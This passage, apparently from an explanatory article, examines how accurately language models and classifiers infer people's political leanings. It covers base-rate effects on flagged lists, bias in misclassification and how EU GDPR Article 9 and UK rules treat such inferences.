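GPT-5 put the politicians in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.94, but assigning each politician their party's average position was much more accurate. The average has an unfair advantage because it is calculated from the same votes used to test the predictions. Even so, GPT-5's knowledge of individual politicians was not enough to make up for its errors in placing their parties. It tended to place Social Democrats too far to the right, including one it put at 6.5 whose votes gave 9.0.

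Adding summaries of the politicians' speeches reduced the error only from 0.75 to 0.73. Someone's words may add little once a model has their party. The study therefore provides little evidence about ordinary users, whose party researchers want to find out.

The German study by Schneider and colleagues predicted one of six parties from text, but it used models fine-tuned on texts labelled by party, so it doesn't test direct prompting either. The best model named the right party for 86 per cent of politicians' tweets of at least 100 words. On new texts of the kinds used in training (speeches and voting-guide statements), a German model with 435 million parameters did better than a version of Llama about seven times its size, with an F1 of 0.84 compared with 0.71.

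Schneider and colleagues also combined the scores for all six parties to place texts that fit more than one. They arranged the parties on a semicircle, with the Left at one end, the liberal FDP at the top and the AfD at the other end. They placed the rest by how often they agreed with these three in the voting guide. They then combined the parties' directions, weighting each by its score, to give the text a position from −1 (left) to 1 (right). A statement calling for good nurseries and flexible work scored 0.45 for the FDP, 0.28 for the Greens and 0.27 for the Social Democrats. This put it at −0.33, moderately left of centre, whereas choosing the FDP alone would have put it at 0.

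A similar calculation might be better than a single party name for describing a voter who agrees with several parties. But Schneider and colleagues checked the positions against ratings of 33 newspapers, not against individual people.

### When few people support a party

Errors matter more when the party of interest is small. Suppose 5 per cent of 10,000 users support a party, and a classifier correctly classifies 80 per cent of supporters and 80 per cent of everyone else. It flags 400 of the 500 supporters, but also 1,900 of the other 9,500 users, so only 17 per cent of the users it flags support the party.

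If half the users supported the party, the same classifier would flag 4,000 supporters and 1,000 others, so 80 per cent of the list would be correct. A score from a balanced test like Lee and colleagues' therefore doesn't measure how reliable such a list would be in a real population. For even half of the first list to be correct, the classifier would have to classify nearly 96 per cent of non-supporters correctly. Keeping only confident answers would help, but would leave out more supporters.

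These errors are less serious for a researcher who only wants to know how many supporters there are. The classifier flags 23 per cent of users, and someone who knows both error rates can work backwards:

(0.23 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.05

This recovers the true share of 5 per cent without identifying anyone, but a small mistake in the assumed error rate can change the estimate substantially. If the classifier flags 20 per cent of non-supporters but the researcher believes it flags 22 per cent, the estimate falls to 1.7 per cent. Uncertain error rates would cause the same problem for projects such as *Artificially intelligent opinion polling* (2026), which describes using a language model to extract voting behaviour and demographic details from social media accounts.

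Models also misclassify some people more often than others. A model that has learned that religious people tend to vote Republican is more likely to misclassify a devout Democrat than a secular one. In the survey sample, GPT-4o predicted the politics of conservatives significantly less accurately than those of liberals and moderates.

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, found a comparable pattern for other traits. They removed messages in which 1,057 ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan had identified themselves, then asked a model to infer each user's age group, gender and country. Even without those messages, the model tended to correctly classify users who matched its default assumptions and misclassify those who did not.

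### Political targeting and European law

Lee and colleagues are mainly worried about microtargeting, in which campaigns send different messages to narrow groups of voters. Profiling someone's politics used to require specialists and a lot of training data, but now it takes only a short prompt. People who avoid politics online may still reveal their leaning when they discuss religion or health. A campaign can tolerate many mistakes, since a wasted advertisement costs it little. An employer or a hostile government could do much more harm by wrongly listing someone as a party's supporter.

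Alizadeh and colleagues report that the OpenAI models they tested never refused to profile an account. They want AI companies to block such profiling in public products but keep controlled access for approved research.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing personal data "revealing" political opinions, religious beliefs, ethnic origin and other sensitive matters unless an exception applies (Article 9(1), reproduced in *Schrems v Meta*, 2024).

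The word "revealing" matters because a model infers a view that the person hasn't stated. The EU's Court of Justice considered inferences in case C-184/20, which concerned an anti-corruption law that required officials to publish their partners' names online. A partner's name can indicate someone's sexual orientation. Addleshaw Goddard's *CJEU issue decision on special category data* explains that the Court had to decide whether this made the name sensitive data, even if a reader might draw the wrong conclusion from it.

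The Court decided that Article 9 covers data that reveal sensitive information indirectly, "following an intellectual operation involving deduction or cross-referencing", as quoted in Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* notes that this applies to political views as well. Inferring a named user's party from posts about religion or cars therefore seems to fall under Article 9, whether the researcher uses a language model, a trained classifier or clustering.

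Britain's data protection regulator takes a narrower view. It accepts that an inference can count as sensitive data, but says this depends on how certain the inference is. That could leave the 1,900 people whom the classifier put on the wrong list with less protection than the 400 it identified correctly.
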